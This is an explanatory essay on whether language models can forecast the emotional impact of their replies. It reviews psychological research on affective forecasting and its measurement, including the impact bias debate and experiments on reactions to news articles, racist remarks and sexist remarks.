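# Can language models predict the emotional impact of their own outputs?

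## What it means to predict an emotional impact

The emotional impact of a text is the difference between how a reader feels after reading it and how they would have felt without it. A language model that is supposed to avoid upsetting people has to predict feelings it cannot observe. A prediction of how someone else will feel is an empathic forecast, while psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast.

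Naming an emotion, ranking texts by their emotional effect, and estimating how much a text will change someone's feelings are separate abilities, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a company rejects a woman's job application after three interviews, and she asks a chatbot what she did wrong. The model drafts a reply that opens with sympathy and then lists two weaknesses in the cover letter she pasted in. The list might upset her, but it might also give her something to work on and leave her calmer than sympathy alone would. A model could correctly identify the disappointment in her message without knowing which of two drafts would upset her more. Even if it knew that, it might not know how much either draft would change her feelings from what they would otherwise have been.

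### Expressed, perceived and elicited emotion

The sympathy in the draft is expressed emotion, the emotion an author puts into a text. A colleague who called the draft warm would be describing perceived emotion, the emotion an observer reads in the text. Elicited emotion is what the applicant herself feels when she reads it. She may perceive the warmth and still feel patronised.

*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) illustrates the gap between a writer's emotions and a reader's with the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final": the journalist may have felt nothing while writing it, but Italian and French readers probably will feel something. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smiling film villain who looks happy but frightens the audience. In that study, viewers rated the characters' emotions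 and their own on separate runs, and the two sets of ratings corresponded to partly separate patterns of brain activity in other viewers.

Music studies give the cleanest measurements of the difference between perceived and felt emotion. Listeners in *Sad music induces pleasant emotion* felt less tragic emotion and more romantic emotion than they perceived in sad pieces. In Gabrielsson's model, which *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music* takes as its starting point, felt emotion can match perceived emotion, oppose it or be unrelated to it. Yet 75% of the relevant music studies collected ratings of perceived emotion only, according to *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*.

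The emotion a dataset records depends on what its raters were asked. For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn collected ratings of 10,062 English sentences in two separate tasks, one about the writer's emotion and one about the reader's. In the reader task, they asked what each sentence would evoke in an average reader rather than what the raters themselves felt, partly because this gave them a more objective ground for excluding careless workers. The "reader" label is therefore an empathic forecast averaged over a handful of people, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would have learned to predict the raters' predictions. The labels in many harm benchmarks, the fixed tests that compare how harmful models' replies are, may also record raters' predictions rather than their own reactions. A newer video benchmark, *E³mo-Bench* (2026), treats expressed and evoked emotion as different targets, but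 it labels each video with only one of them, so it can't be used to study how the two relate within the same video.

Readers often misidentify the emotion behind a text. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), 1,101 people supplied 7,200 of their own social media posts and labelled the emotion they had felt at the time and the emotion they had expressed. Three readers per post then tried to recover those labels for 1,440 of the posts. On F1, a classification score from 0 to 1, individual readers scored .47 against the writer's own label, a majority vote of readers .48, and the best trained model .51. Readers agreed with each other more (.57) than with the writer, so they shared some mistakes, and agreement among annotators is a poor guarantee that they are right. Readers scored .25 lower on the tenth of posts where the writer's main feeling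 differed from the one expressed. The dataset has no labels for what the readers themselves felt, which is a separate question.

### What measures of feeling capture and miss

Researchers check a forecast against experienced affect, the feeling a person reports during or after an event. They usually measure it with a questionnaire, and one of the most popular is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). Respondents rate twenty words such as "inspired", "upset" and "nervous" from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to one positive and one negative score.

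PANAS misses some emotions, according to *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* (Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones, 2016). Its designers chose words that kept the positive and negative scores statistically independent, which meant dropping "sad", "down" and "angry". Most of the remaining words describe agitated states, so a rejected applicant who feels flat and hopeless could score low on the negative scale. A furious applicant could even score high on the positive scale, because positive scores have risen in experiments that made people angry. In an earlier experiment by Harmon-Jones and colleagues, people wrote about their own death and their PANAS scores did not change. The researchers concluded that emotion had played no part, but they now call that reasoning flawed. Their replacement questionnaire scores eight emotions separately, so it can also distinguish a reader who is angered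 by a criticism from one who is saddened by it.

All self-report depends on whether people notice what they feel, whether they are willing to say so, and when they are asked. Winkler and Appel (2024) point out in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* that a single rating at the end of a story gives the same average for a reader whose distress rose as for one whose distress fell. Stopping readers midway, however, breaks their absorption in the text. Film viewers can turn a dial to rate their feelings as they watch, but readers move at different speeds, which makes continuous ratings harder to match to the words. Some researchers therefore ask readers to write an "E" in the margin whenever they feel something and describe each feeling afterwards. Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose to interrupt readers in *LitArc-Bench*, where 81 adults in Beijing read literary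 excerpts in seven short segments and rated their own feelings after each.

Ratings collected later depend on memory. People usually recall stronger feelings than the average of what they reported at the time, which psychologists call the memory-experience gap. The gap tends to be larger for negative emotion, according to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, but *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* lists studies that found it only for positive feelings, only for negative ones, or not at all. Frequent questioning isn't a neutral standard either. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* raises the problem that repeated self-rating can change how people use the scale. Whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on which ratings it is compared with. Suppose the applicant reports distress of 40, 30 and 20 over the evening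 and remembers it the next day as 45. A forecast of 45 would match her memory but be 15 points above the average of her evening ratings.

Physiological signals don't depend on a person's memory or politeness, but they provide much less information than self-reports. Skin conductance, which electrodes measure from slight sweating on the palm or fingers, tracks arousal but cannot distinguish fury from delight. It also responds to novelty and deep breathing, and Winkler and Appel estimate that about 10% of people show no variation in it. Software that classifies facial expressions does best on joy and worse on anger, fear and sadness, which makes it less useful for studying distress. It may also label a face angry when the person is only concentrating. Combining bodily signals may not identify a particular emotion either. In *Variation is the norm*, the psychologist Barrett cites four meta-analyses,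 covering hundreds of experiments, that found no consistent and specific pattern in the autonomic nervous system for different emotions. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* notes that evidence is mixed on whether bodily responses and self-reports move together, so sweating palms are not enough to reject a reader's report that she feels fine.

### Bias and relative accuracy

Suppose the forecasts and the reported feelings use the same scale. Write Fᵢ for the forecast in case i, Eᵢ for the feeling that the person reports, and n for the number of cases. Bias is the average of forecast minus experience:

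bias = (1/n) × Σ(Fᵢ − Eᵢ)

A positive bias in forecasts of distress means that the forecaster expects more distress, on average, than people report. People's tendency to expect stronger or longer-lasting feelings than they later report is called the impact bias. Bias is one component of absolute accuracy, which is how close predicted levels are to reported levels. A forecaster with no bias can still be inaccurate, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

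Relative accuracy is the correlation between forecasts and experiences, with F̄ and Ē as their averages:

r = Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)(Eᵢ − Ē) / √[Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)² × Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²]

The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't measure constant error, so adding 40 to every forecast leaves r unchanged.

*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) compares how 295 people felt just after a personal event with how they had predicted they would feel four weeks earlier, on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation was .70 and the mean error about −0.5, so people felt slightly better than they had expected. Participants had named either a good event or a bad one, and the published group means imply that knowing only which kind it was would be enough to reach a correlation of about .45. The correlation measures relative accuracy, which always depends on how different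 the cases are, since it is easier to tell a birthday party from a bad diagnosis than to tell two polite rejection letters apart.

An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Five texts cause distress of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in their readers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and two forecasters predict these scores.

| Text | Reported distress | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
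| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Bias | | +40 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1 | −1 |

Forecaster A is useful when a model has five drafts and needs the gentlest, because its forecasts correctly rank text 1 as the gentlest and put every other pair in the right order too. It is useless for applying a fixed limit. A rule that blocks every text with forecast distress above 45 would block all five, when only text 5 should be blocked. Subtracting 40 from each forecast would fix this completely, but nobody can know how much to subtract without first collecting reports from some readers.

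Forecaster B correctly predicts the average distress caused by the five texts, since its forecasts and the reports both average 30. But when asked for the gentlest draft, B recommends text 5, the most distressing one. Under the same limit of 45, B blocks the harmless text 1 and lets text 5 through. Its zero bias also depends on which texts are in the batch, and on texts 1 and 2 alone the bias would be +30. B's errors still average 24 points in size, compared with 40 for A, so ranking the forecasters by average error size would put B first.

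Real forecasters fall between these extremes, but one can still track changes in ratings better than another while making larger errors. Su and colleagues compared ratings by the language model GPT-5.6-sol with the average ratings of their Beijing readers. The model's pleasantness ratings followed the rises and falls within an excerpt well, with a median correlation of .725, but were on average 0.71 points too low on a scale from 1 to 9. A simpler method, which averaged dictionary scores for emotional words, had a correlation of only .259. Its typical error was still about half a point smaller than the model's, because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

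### Impact on one reader

Bias and correlation, as set out so far, concern levels of feeling. Impact is a difference between two levels. For reader i:

impactᵢ = Yᵢ(text) − Yᵢ(no text)

Here Yᵢ(text) is how the reader feels after reading the text, and Yᵢ(no text) is how the same reader would have felt at that moment without reading it. Only one of the two is ever observable, because the applicant either reads the reply or does not, and no instrument can measure how she would have felt otherwise.

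The change in a person's distress after she reads a reply can differ from the reply's impact, because her distress might have changed anyway. Suppose her distress is 70 when she writes and 55 an hour after the reply. If it would have fallen to 40 without the reply, the reply left her 15 points more distressed than she would have been. Researchers can estimate the average impact by randomly choosing who receives a reply and comparing the average distress of the two groups. This does not reveal the impact on any one person, and an average impact of zero could mean that the reply soothed half its readers and upset the rest.

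A forecaster can also predict how distressed users will be without knowing how a reply will affect them. If one user starts with a distress score of 80 and another with a score of 10, almost anybody could guess which will be more distressed after nearly any reply. Such guesses would correlate highly with the users' later scores without containing any information about the reply.

Suppose that every reader's distress would have been at 30 with no text. Texts 1 and 2 then lower distress by 20 and 10 points, text 3 has no effect, and texts 4 and 5 raise it. Forecaster A ranks the texts perfectly but expects all five to raise distress above 30, and so would advise the model to send nothing, even though two of the texts would have helped. This error is harmless when the model is choosing between two drafts, because the no-text level is the same for both. It becomes serious when the alternative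 to a draft is silence or a refusal, because the model must then predict whether the reader will end up above or below 30.

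## How accurately people forecast their own feelings

When forecasting her own feelings, the rejected applicant could draw on knowledge that no chatbot has, such as how much she wanted the job, how her last rejection felt and what else is going on in her life. Yet people still tend to overestimate their own emotional reactions. In *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) attribute this impact bias mainly to two oversights. Their examples include people who overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and academics who overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure.

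### Focalism and immune neglect

Focalism is the tendency to give too much weight to the event one has in mind. If the applicant is asked on Monday how happy she would be on Friday after a rejection, she will probably picture the rejection email and base her forecast on how much that upsets her. By Friday, a deadline, a dinner with friends and a bad night's sleep will also have affected her mood, and she may think about the rejection only a few times. Her forecast was too gloomy because it left out these other events. The same oversight would make her too optimistic about Friday if she expected an offer.

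*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes some of the main evidence, a study of college football fans that Wilson and colleagues published in 2000. The fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness. They also overestimated how much they would think about the game, which helped explain the first error. When fans first listed in detail how they would spend the days after the game, including classes and meals, their forecasts were less extreme but still too extreme.

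Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) proposed the other cause in *Immune Neglect*. They call the mental processes that soften bad feelings the "psychological immune system". The applicant might decide that the company was badly run, or that the interviews taught her something, and her distress would then fade faster. People are mostly unaware of these processes, so they leave them out of their forecasts and expect distress to last too long. They found this pattern in six studies.

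Either mistake can occur without the other. If the applicant did think about nothing but the rejection all week, her forecast would not suffer from focalism, but she could still recover sooner than she expected because each thought of the rejection hurt less than the last.

### Did people misread the question?

In most studies of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel in general some time afterwards. Later, once the event has happened, they ask people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that many participants misread the first question. Someone who has just imagined a rejection may take "how happy will you feel?" to mean how happy she will feel about the rejection. Her forecast of that feeling could be accurate and still count as an error, because researchers compare it with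 her overall mood. This differs from focalism, in which she understands the question but forecasts her overall mood incorrectly.

People's general mood can differ greatly from their feelings about a specific event. In a study by Whalen and colleagues, cited by Levine and colleagues, people kept electronic diaries of their feelings a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday feelings were about the same in both periods, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks.

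Levine and colleagues tested their suspicion on 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some were asked about their happiness in general and others about their happiness with the result, but the wording made almost no difference to their predictions. McCain supporters predicted 3.01 for their general happiness and 3.06 for their happiness with the result. After the election, McCain supporters who rated their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their feelings about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Obama supporters were slightly happier about the result than they had predicted.

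People's forecasts correlated with their reports at .89 for feelings about Obama's victory and only .30 for happiness in general. The .89 is somewhat inflated because it pools two groups that felt very differently about the victory.

In a follow-up, 200 students predicted their feelings after a future election and then chose between descriptions of what the question had meant. Among those asked about their happiness in general, 75% chose the description about the election result from one pair of options, and 81% chose it from another. The students who misread the question this way also predicted more happiness than those who read it correctly.

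The exam-grade experiment was designed to change how people read the question. Two weeks before a psychology midterm, 181 students predicted how happy they would feel, in general, in the week after getting a grade that was lower than, equal to or higher than they expected. One group answered right after imagining the grade, as in most studies. The other group first answered two extra questions: how happy they would feel about the grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students had just rated their feelings about the grade, so they had little reason to think the general question was about those feelings too.

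Sixty percent of the students expected an A of some kind, but only 18% got one. Among the 140 who did worse than they expected, those who answered the usual question had predicted a happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. Students predicted their feelings about the disappointing grade itself even more accurately, forecasting 4.34 and reporting 4.04, an error of 0.30.

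Those forecasts about the grade had almost no bias, but they were poor at predicting which students would feel better or worse than others. Across all the students who made forecasts, the correlation between forecast and reported feelings was .31. One reason may be that each student made a single forecast for a grade "lower than expected", which could mean anything from narrowly missing a B to failing the exam.

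Levine and colleagues then conducted a meta-analysis of 84 published studies with 9,870 participants. They measured bias with Hedges's g, which expresses the gap between forecast and reported feeling in standard deviations. A positive g means people expected stronger emotion than they reported. The overall g was 0.55, a medium effect by the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), but it varied with what the researchers asked after the event and how soon they asked.

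| Question about the actual feeling | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Feelings in general, at once | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings about the event, at once | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Only the first estimate is clearly above zero, but that doesn't prove that people are accurate in the other three cases. The 0.37 estimate comes from only seven studies, and its interval reaches almost as high as the 0.80 estimate. The −0.01 estimate is an average of seven studies whose results range from an overestimate of 0.45 to an underestimate of 0.58.

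### Wilson and Gilbert's objections

Wilson and Gilbert, in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), rejected these conclusions. They argued that the meta-analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, included experimental conditions meant to reduce the bias, and recorded some effects in the wrong direction. Levine, Lench and colleagues, in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), replied that they had applied the same rules to every study, whereas Wilson and Gilbert had picked individual studies to add or recode.

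Wilson and Gilbert thought it was nonsensical for Levine and colleagues to classify ratings as delayed when people gave them a couple of minutes after an event, or after a few filler questions, because the participants were obviously still thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which people read a newspaper article. Forecasts roughly matched people's feelings straight after reading, but were much higher than their feelings after a two-minute video. This supports the classification, but it also means that a forecast can be right about how someone feels at first and wrong very soon afterwards.

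Two of the other objections change the estimates substantially. Excluding the conditions meant to reduce the bias raises the estimate for feelings about an event after a delay from 0.37 to 0.53. Wilson and Gilbert's recoding raises the estimate for immediate feelings about an event from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 if the most disputed studies are left out. In one of those studies, on spring-break holidays, people overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings. Wilson and Gilbert treated the holiday as a good event when scoring pleasant feelings and as a bad one when scoring unpleasant feelings. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert did this for no other event, and that doing it consistently would have reversed the bias in many of their own best-known studies.

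The best-supported point in the reply is the difference between the rows of the table. The bias remains largest for general feelings after a delay, even without the disputed conditions and with some of the recoding accepted. This is a weaker claim than the claim that people forecast their feelings about events accurately. A g of 0.35 or 0.50 would be a real bias, and whether the true figure is closer to those values or to zero depends on how one codes a handful of studies.

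Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that the exam results might reflect reduced focalism, since the extra questions could have made students think beyond the grade. Levine and colleagues replied that students who got the extra questions expected to think about their grade just as much as the others did. They also cited a study about an imagined space-station disaster, in which misreading the question and expecting to think about the disaster were independently associated with more extreme forecasts.

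So misreading is probably a separate cause, but it may not explain much of the exam result. In another sample of 163 students, the extra questions cut the share who misread the question from 63% to 39% on one measure, and raised the happiness students predicted after a poor grade by 1.46 points. Levine and colleagues estimated that the change in how students read the question accounted for only 0.14 points of that increase. Either the extra questions worked mostly in some other way, or the two multiple-choice items used to check students' understanding measured it poorly.

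Wilson and Gilbert agree with Levine and colleagues that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. Christophe and Hansenne followed Levine and colleagues' advice and asked about the event itself, yet their participants' forecasts were still too gloomy, especially for bad events. This gives some support to Wilson and Gilbert's view that people overestimate these feelings too. The disagreement matters for a chatbot's reply because a reply that hurts the applicant while she reads it may have no effect on her mood the next day.

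### Predicting who will feel worst

Forecasts that are too extreme on average can still show who will be most upset. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed raw data from 16 studies in which 1,074 people forecast and later reported their feelings about the same event. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that they found better relative accuracy (who would feel more strongly than others) than absolute accuracy (how strongly each person would feel). Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients generally take a positive result less badly than they expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide who most needs a counsellor.

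How useful would that be? The mean correlation in the meta-analysis was .28, according to Levine and colleagues, and that is weak. If forecasts and feelings are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, the chance that forecasts put two randomly chosen people in the right order is:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

If the correlation is .28, the clinic would use the forecasts to send the counsellor to the right person 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the .70 that Christophe and Hansenne found, it would be right 75% of the time. The forecasts would help, but the clinic would still often send the counsellor to the wrong person.

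### Forecasts of ordinary days

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied ordinary days rather than infrequent events such as elections and midterms. In their first study, 209 adults in Australia rated eight feelings, such as "relaxed", "excited", "sad" and "anxious", from 0 to 100 in nine short phone surveys a day for a week. Each evening they forecast how they would feel overall the next day and then rated the current day. They also forecast the whole week before it began and rated it at the end. Moeck and colleagues could therefore compare each forecast with ratings people gave in the moment and ratings they gave later from memory. The table shows forecast minus reported feeling.

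| Forecast | Error against momentary ratings | Error against later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | +3.27 | +2.07 |
| Negative feelings, next day | +5.73 | −0.19 |
| Positive feelings, next week | +3.29 | −2.15 |
| Negative feelings, next week | +15.98 | +8.10 |

The two negative numbers are too small to distinguish from zero, so whether people overestimated the next day's negative feelings depends on which ratings are treated as the truth. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts agree better with later ratings because both draw on memory.

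The paper describes the errors as small, and most of them are on a 100-point scale. But the average momentary rating for negative feelings was only 23.7. Relative to that average, people overestimated their negative feelings by about a quarter for the next day and about two-thirds for the week.

The daily forecasts predicted differences between people much better than differences between one person's days. When one person's forecasts of negative feeling were typically 10 points higher than another's, their momentary ratings were about 8 points higher. But when a person forecast a day 10 points worse than their own usual, it turned out only about 2.5 points worse. Someone who knows she is generally anxious can do well on the comparison between people without knowing anything about tomorrow.

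In the second study, 69 students and Stanford alumni named the event they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how they had felt. Their forecasts were slightly pessimistic, with 0.16 points more negative feeling and 0.15 points less positive feeling than they reported. The forecasts tracked differences between days better than those in the first study. When someone expected an event to feel one point worse than usual, it felt about half a point worse, compared with about a quarter of a point for the first study's evening ratings. Having a specific event in mind may have helped.

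The events were mild, with an average negative rating below 2, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts of serious distress. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, participants said that the situation had not gone at all as they expected. Moeck and colleagues excluded 28 of those surveys because the situation had clearly not happened. Some of the remaining error probably came from participants misjudging what would happen, rather than how it would feel.

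### Underestimates and differences between emotions

People sometimes feel more strongly than they expected. In research that Levine and colleagues cite, widows and widowers underestimated how much grief they would feel around the anniversary of their partner's death. Moeck and colleagues mention studies in which people underestimated how bad social exclusion would feel, and others in which they underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to strangers. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) describes a study in which people whose candidate won an election felt more negative emotion than they had predicted. Sometimes the errors have no consistent direction. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, about two-thirds of people's forecasts of how they would feel while studying were within half a scale point of what they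 later reported, and the rest were too high about as often as too low.

Buechel and colleagues proposed a theory of when each error occurs. They expect people to overestimate most when an event seems important, likely and close. In Moeck and colleagues' second study, the unpleasant events were likely and close but not always important, and people overestimated only slightly how bad they would feel.

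Forecasts can be very accurate when people have already lived through the event. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 US adults for ten years and asked them to predict their feelings about the attacks one, two and seven years ahead. Participants underestimated their sadness, fear and anger by 0.13 points on a five-point scale over one year and overestimated them by 0.16 over seven. Just after the attacks they felt anger and fear about equally, but they correctly predicted more anger than fear for the following year. They already knew how they felt about the attacks when they made their forecasts, but the forecasts were still somewhat predictive after Doré and colleagues adjusted for current and remembered feelings. Only about a tenth of the people who answered the first survey completed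 all four, so the sample may not be typical.

A total score for negative feeling can hide differences between emotions such as anger and fear. In Moeck and colleagues' first study, people overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be the next day, but not how relaxed or peaceful. Anxiety was the only negative emotion they overestimated relative to their evening ratings. For unpleasant events, they overestimated boredom, embarrassment, anxiety and anger, but not sadness or disgust. The errors for boredom and anxiety were twice the error for negative feeling overall.

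People can also make different errors about the same emotion in different situations. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overestimated their regret after a negotiation unexpectedly failed, but students who got better marks than they expected had slightly underestimated their regret. Patel and Urry found that recent studies have mostly measured high-energy emotions such as excitement, anger and nervousness, and seldom calm, tiredness or boredom. So there is much less evidence on whether the applicant could predict feeling flat after a rejection than on whether she could predict feeling nervous or angry.

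## Forecasts of distress compared with reactions to real text and speech

A smaller group of experiments tests forecasts about a text or spoken remark, which is closer to a chatbot's reply than an election, exam grade or break-up is. Some participants, called forecasters, predict how they would feel if they read or heard it. Others, called experiencers, read or hear it and report how they feel. Usually nobody does both, so researchers compare the average forecast with the average report. They can detect a bias, or a wrong guess about which of two texts is more upsetting, but they can't tell whether the people who expect to be most upset end up the most upset.

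### Forecasts that were too high

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a fake newspaper article about a baby boy who suffocated when his playpen collapsed at his babysitter's home. All 143 participants were female students, because the article had barely affected men in a pilot test. Twenty-nine of the students read the article. The other 114 read four-sentence summaries and predicted how they would feel if they read a whole article. Everyone had already rated their feelings from 1 to 9, so the researchers could calculate how much fear and worry rose in the students who read the article, and how much the others expected theirs to rise.

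In one version of the article, the parents had bought a new playpen from a safe brand, and the babysitter left the boy alone for two minutes. In the other, the playpen came from a garage sale, and the babysitter forgot to lock it and watched soap operas for an hour.

| Version | Predicted rise | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| Careful adults | 2.42 | 1.34 |
| Careless adults | 2.21 | 0.12 |

Gilbert and colleagues expected readers to recover faster when they could blame somebody, because blame lets people keep believing that the world is fair. The theory of immune neglect implies that forecasters would miss this. Forecasters clearly overestimated readers' distress, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. Their errors did not differ significantly between the two versions. The versions also differed in more than blame. The boy in the careless version had severe brain damage and only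 two or three years to live, and his parents lived in a trailer in Mississippi rather than a suburb in Virginia. Readers may have reacted less strongly for any of these reasons.

The scores may also understate how distressed readers felt. The researchers never asked about sadness, which is probably the most common reaction to a story about a dead baby. They asked about unease and happiness but left both out of the final score because neither fit well with fear and worry. A reader who felt very sad could therefore have scored almost zero.

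Another of their experiments used criticism of the reader, which is closer to the rejected applicant's situation. Students completed personality questionnaires, and some then received a slip of paper saying they had the least flattering of three personality types. The researchers told some students that a computer program had classified them and others that two experienced clinicians had. Among students who thought well of themselves, forecasters expected a happiness of 3.40 out of 7 five minutes after the computer's verdict, but those who received it reported 5.31. For the clinicians' verdict, the forecast was 4.36 and the reported happiness was 3.80, so people may have felt slightly worse than forecasters expected. Two of these four averages come from only five people each, so the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers also assumed in 1998 that people would easily dismiss a computer's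 opinion, which may be less true of a chatbot whose advice they have asked for.

*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the experiment with the largest gap between forecasts and reactions. The psychologist Kerry Kawakami and colleagues recruited 120 volunteers, none of them Black. Half sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a disparaging remark about Black people, or used a racial slur. The other volunteers only heard about the scene and predicted how they would react.

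Forecasters expected either remark to upset them a great deal, but the volunteers who heard one were no more distressed than those who heard no remark. The experiment comes close to measuring emotional impact as defined at the start because it included a version with no remark, and the average impact on reported distress was about zero. Volunteers also chose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task. Only 10–20% of forecasters said they would choose the white actor, while 63% of those in the room did.

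Researchers disagree about why these forecasts were wrong. John Dovidio, one of Kawakami's co-authors, told the Yale Daily News that a remark that matches our unconscious biases seems less wrong than we expect it to. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested that people who read about or watched the scene were thinking of themselves as egalitarians, and so predicted the emotions an egalitarian would feel.

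The people predicting their reactions may also have wanted to look good. Yong doubts this, because the volunteers in the room were under the same social pressure. But the pressure was not quite the same, because it is easy to predict outrage at a stranger in a story, whereas the volunteers in the room rated their feelings after the Black actor had returned, when all three people filled in a survey.

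### Expecting the wrong text to be worse

Overestimates of distress mainly affect a choice between two drafts when they are larger for one than for the other. Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James (2008) found such a case. According to Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015), forecasters read a brief about a newspaper article on a deadly disaster and predicted, from 1 to 9, how sad the full article would make them. Those whose brief mentioned 10,000 deaths predicted more sadness than those whose brief mentioned five. Among people who read the full article, the number of deaths made no difference. An editor who relied on the forecasts would have wrongly expected the article about five deaths to be easier on readers.

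In a follow-up, people who looked at photographs of 500 supposed victims felt sadder than people who looked at photographs of 15, but people who read only the numbers felt no sadder about 500 than about 15. A forecast based on the facts alone would therefore miss the effect of how they are presented.

Bosson, Pinel and Vandello (2010) studied two kinds of sexism whose harms forecasters may even rank in the wrong order. Hostile sexism is openly angry or insulting, such as calling a woman a rude name. Benevolent sexism is kindly but patronising, such as telling her not to worry her pretty head. The researchers asked 113 students to imagine that a woman had just experienced one kind or the other and to estimate how she would feel. Of the students, 51 were men, 44 were women who said they had never experienced sexism, and 18 were women who had experienced both kinds. Another 75 women described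 an incident from their own lives and recalled how they had felt.

Forecasters expected much more anger and disgust after hostile sexism than after benevolent sexism. The women who recalled real incidents reported slightly more after benevolent sexism, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .09). Forecasters overestimated both these feelings and the time a woman would take to recover for hostile sexism, and underestimated both for benevolent sexism. For depression and fear, they overestimated the effect of hostile sexism but were fairly accurate about benevolent sexism. The 18 women who had experienced both kinds misjudged anger and disgust in the same way as everyone else, so experience did not seem to correct the error.

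The evidence that forecasters exaggerated the gap is stronger than the evidence that they reversed it, but even the apparent exaggeration may result from the study's design. Each woman chose which incident to describe. Most patronising remarks are probably forgettable, so the ones that women remember and recognise as sexist may be unusually hurtful. Forecasters imagined an unspecified incident, which may have been much more ordinary. Bosson and colleagues also acknowledge that memories of emotions can be distorted, and they recommend exposing women to the same incident in a laboratory.

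Dardenne and colleagues (2007) had already run a similar experiment, although they measured performance rather than feelings. As Bosson and colleagues describe it, women heard a job recruiter give one of three speeches and then took working memory tests. In one speech, the recruiter complained about having to hire "people of the weaker sex". In another, the recruiter assured the women that their male colleagues would help them get used to the job. The third contained nothing sexist. Women who heard the reassuring speech did worse than those who heard the neutral one, apparently because doubts about their own abilities distracted them. Women who heard the hostile speech did as well as the neutral group.

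Bosson and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that forecasters pay attention to the tone of a remark, while its target also hears the message that she is inferior. If they are right, people who judge a chatbot's reply by its warmth may underestimate how much it hurts, and a benchmark built on their judgements would contain the same error.

### Dehumanising comments online

In a master's thesis, *Forecasting the Emotional Cost of Online Dehumanization*, Bagherian Shamir (2026) set out to extend Kawakami's work to the internet and found no forecasting error. Experiencers read a short article about rising immigration to the United States, followed by comments from X users that either did or did not contain dehumanising language. They then rated their current feelings on PANAS, a questionnaire of twenty emotion words. Forecasters read a brief explanation of the article and comments, imagined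 coming across them, and predicted their feelings on the same questionnaire.

Across both groups, dehumanising comments were associated with more negative feeling and a greater willingness to report the post. Forecasters' ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had read the comments, and dehumanising language did not create a gap between the two groups. While data were still being collected, Bagherian Shamir had predicted in an abstract in the conference programme *SOURCE 2026* (2026) that forecasters would overestimate reactions, especially to the dehumanising comments.

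The thesis is decent evidence that people don't misjudge this kind of text as badly as Gilbert's students misjudged the article. Its abstract gives a sample of 237 people at that stage. If they were split evenly between the four groups, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an overall gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between forecasters and readers. The gap in the playpen experiment was about 0.8 standard deviations, which a study of this size would almost certainly have detected.

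This result is much weaker evidence that forecasters make no error. In Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average overestimate was only 0.16 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings straight after an event, as Bagherian Shamir did. A study with 237 people would detect an error that small about one time in four. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in error between dehumanising and ordinary comments only if the error were about 0.73 standard deviations larger for the dehumanising ones. PANAS also leaves out "sad" and "angry", so forecasters could have misjudged either emotion without changing the total much.

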